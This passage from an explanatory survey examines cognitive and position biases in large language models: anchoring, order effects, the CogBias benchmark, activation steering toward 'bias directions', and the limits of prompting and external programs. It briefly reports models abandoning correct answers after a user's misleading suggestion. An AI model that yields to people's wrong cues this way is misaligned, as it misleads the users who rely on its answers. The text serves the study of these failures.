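This supports the claim that early anchors have more influence in those 12 models, but not that the causal mask causes it, because all 12 have one and no model without one was tested. Writers often put important information first, so a model could also learn from their texts to give early sentences more weight. The part of Flan-T5 that reads the prompt has no causal mask, yet the model scored 0.33 for anchoring in the 2025 study by Itzhak and colleagues, so anchoring can arise without a mask on the prompt.

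Wu and colleagues also tested people, and report that an anchor's position had an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. But the effect calculated from the averages and standard deviations they give is about 0.79.

Other theoretical work describes a weaker tendency. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that the mask favours early tokens in deep networks, but that the way models encode position partly offsets this. An earlier theory predicted that attention would collapse entirely onto the first token, but according to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), this does not happen in large modern models.

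Averaging over every order also takes more runs as the number of items grows. Two summaries need two runs. Four answer options need 24, and *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) ran all 24 in its tests. Ten options would need 3.6 million, but averaging over a random sample of k orders leaves a typical error of at most 0.5/√k, or 0.05 with 100 orders.

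A different model design can prevent order bias without the averaging. According to *RoToR* (2025), this requires changing both the causal mask and the encoding of position. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that gives every option the same positions and processes each option without using the others, so their order can't affect the answer, apart from rounding. *Set-LLM* (2025) reports removing order bias this way without reducing accuracy or increasing running time. Most current LLMs don't use these designs.

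### Finding and altering a bias direction

The benchmark *CogBias* groups biases into four families, and its researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on each:

- Judgement biases include anchoring and sunk costs. A trigger in the question moved the average answer by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points.
- Information-processing biases come from how a prompt presents its content. Between 30% and 66% of the models' choices depended on the order of two texts.
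- Social biases appear when a model uses a stereotype to fill a gap in the evidence. The models correctly declined to guess in 83% to 91% of cases.
- Response biases include picking the first option in an opinion survey. The models did so 77% to 79% of the time, against 37% by chance.

The researchers first tried to reduce these biases with prompts, for example by telling the model to rely only on objective facts. The prompts raised accuracy by 5.9 points on social questions but lowered it by 4.4 points on judgement questions. Among the judgement questions, accuracy rose from 18% to 24% on framing but fell from 43% to 22% on hyperbolic discounting.

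The largest apparent improvement was in response biases, where the score for choosing independently of position rose by 40.5 points. This gain doesn't show that the instruction worked, because the improved version also shuffled the options. If "get better" always comes first, a model that always prefers that answer will pick the first option every time. Shuffling spreads its choices across all positions even if its preference hasn't changed.

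They then altered the two open-weight models from inside. At each layer, a network represents the text it has read as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a piece of guidance, which encouraged the model to trust a mental shortcut in one version and to doubt it in the other. They calculated

bias direction = average activations with the trusting guidance − average activations with the doubting guidance

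and scaled the result to a length of 1. While the model was answering, they subtracted a multiple of it:

new activations = old activations − strength × bias direction

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (5, 2) with the trusting guidance and (2, 6) with the doubting guidance. Dividing the difference, (3, −4), by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). At a strength of 2, the method subtracts twice this direction from (5, 2), giving (3.8, 3.6), which is closer to the doubting average.

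A simple classifier identified which guidance a prompt contained from the activations, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. An earlier attempt had reached over 99%, but only one prompt in each pair contained an instruction, so the classifier had just detected whether an instruction was present. The improved pairs reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because the two pieces of guidance still use different words.

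The researchers report that steering lowered bias scores by 26% to 32% and that Llama lost almost no accuracy, but these two results come from different settings. The table shows the results at the steering strengths they used to test accuracy, averaged over 25 benchmarks.

| Family | Llama: bias reduction | Llama: change in accuracy | Qwen: bias reduction | Qwen: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
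| Judgement | 6% | +0.1 points | 14% | −19.0 points |
| Information processing | 5% | +0.3 | 13% | −10.8 |
| Social | 9% | −0.9 | 14% | −0.3 |
| Response | 7% | 0.0 | 15% | −1.1 |

These accuracy tests used a strength of 0.1 for Llama, but its larger reductions required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. In a preliminary check with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0. Some of the larger reductions may therefore have occurred because the model no longer answered sensibly.

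Random directions lowered bias scores about as well as learned ones. At a strength of 1.5, the learned direction for judgement lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121, and random directions lowered it by 0.111. None of the eight combinations of model and family showed a reliable difference between learned and random directions. The learned directions had a slight advantage overall, but most of the effect seems to come from disturbing the network rather than from removing a particular bias.

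Gupta and colleagues reduced a model's attention to the cue itself, in this case a user's suggestion. In Gemma-2-2b, cutting this attention to a tenth removed 75% of the extra wrong answers that the suggestion caused. Because the method doesn't distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones, it also removed 76% of the benefit of correct suggestions.

### Scale, reasoning, prompts and programs

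Larger models make fewer mistakes on questions with a calculable answer, but size has had mixed effects on preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices contained fewer cycles but fit hyperbolic discounting more closely. In the 2023 study by Itzhak and colleagues, the larger of two Flan-T5 models had higher bias scores on three of five measures.

Longer reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer from the question. Gupta and colleagues report that when Tulu-3-8B reasoned before answering, the share of correct answers it abandoned after a misleading cue fell from 84% to 10% for arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% for knowledge questions. A model can recalculate a sum by reasoning, but can't use reasoning to retrieve a fact it doesn't know. Reasoning can also make answers worse, as when Qwen3-32B reasoned its way into dismissing the altered conditions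 of a famous puzzle.

Prompting is an easy but unreliable way to reduce bias. Bini and colleagues' instruction to act as a rational investor helped only slightly, and warnings recovered only part of what LLMs acting as buyers lost to high opening prices. Asking for several estimates reduced framing errors but increased errors on Bayes problems. Naming a bias in the prompt may also cause the model to show it. Deleting an irrelevant detail or averaging the answers over both presentation orders is safer, because neither depends on the model following an instruction.

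An external program removes calculation errors. Code removed them for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the protein problem, and a calculator for upper confidence bound (UCB) scores removed them for a small Qwen model choosing between two helpers.

The program can't correct a biased number that the model enters. Suppose a vivid story leads the model to enter a base rate of 5% in the medical-test problem instead of 1%. The odds become 5/95 × 9 = 45/95, and the program returns 32% instead of 8.33%. Programs are also little help with moral advice or with deciding how much weight a user's opinion deserves, because people would first have to agree on a formula.

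### Repairing a formula and repairing an LLM

A designer can often repair a scoring formula by changing one number. In the earlier example of a lender, 80% of the applicants in group A who would repay got a loan, compared with 28 of the 40 (70%) in group B. Suppose a lower cut-off for group B would give loans to four more people who would repay and five more who would not. The gap would disappear, since 32 of 40 is also 80%, but the lender would make five more bad loans. The lender can check both effects on past records before changing the cut-off, although the law may forbid separate cut-offs for the two groups.

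The effect of a weight is just as easy to trace. If the designer raises the weight on missed payments by 0.1, every applicant's score changes by 0.1 for each missed payment, and nothing else in the formula changes. Deleting an input such as race is less dependable, because another input, such as address, can stand in for it. Improving one measure of fairness can also worsen another, as happened with income predictions.

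Earlier systems that learn their own representations are harder to repair. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a gender direction from word embeddings, much as *CogBias* later did with activations. But Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that words with similar stereotypes still clustered afterwards. KataGo's developers trained it against a known attack, but a new opponent still beat it in most games.

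An LLM that does one fixed task, such as GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on loan and income records, can be almost as easy to test as a classifier. A general chatbot is harder to test because it has no fixed list of tasks to check.

The nearest equivalent to deleting an input is leaving out part of the pretraining text. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 small models that differed only in their pretraining text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Removing any one source increased bias about physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs and about religion on StereoSet. Each change requires training a new model from scratch, and its effect on one kind of bias did not reliably predict its effect on the others.
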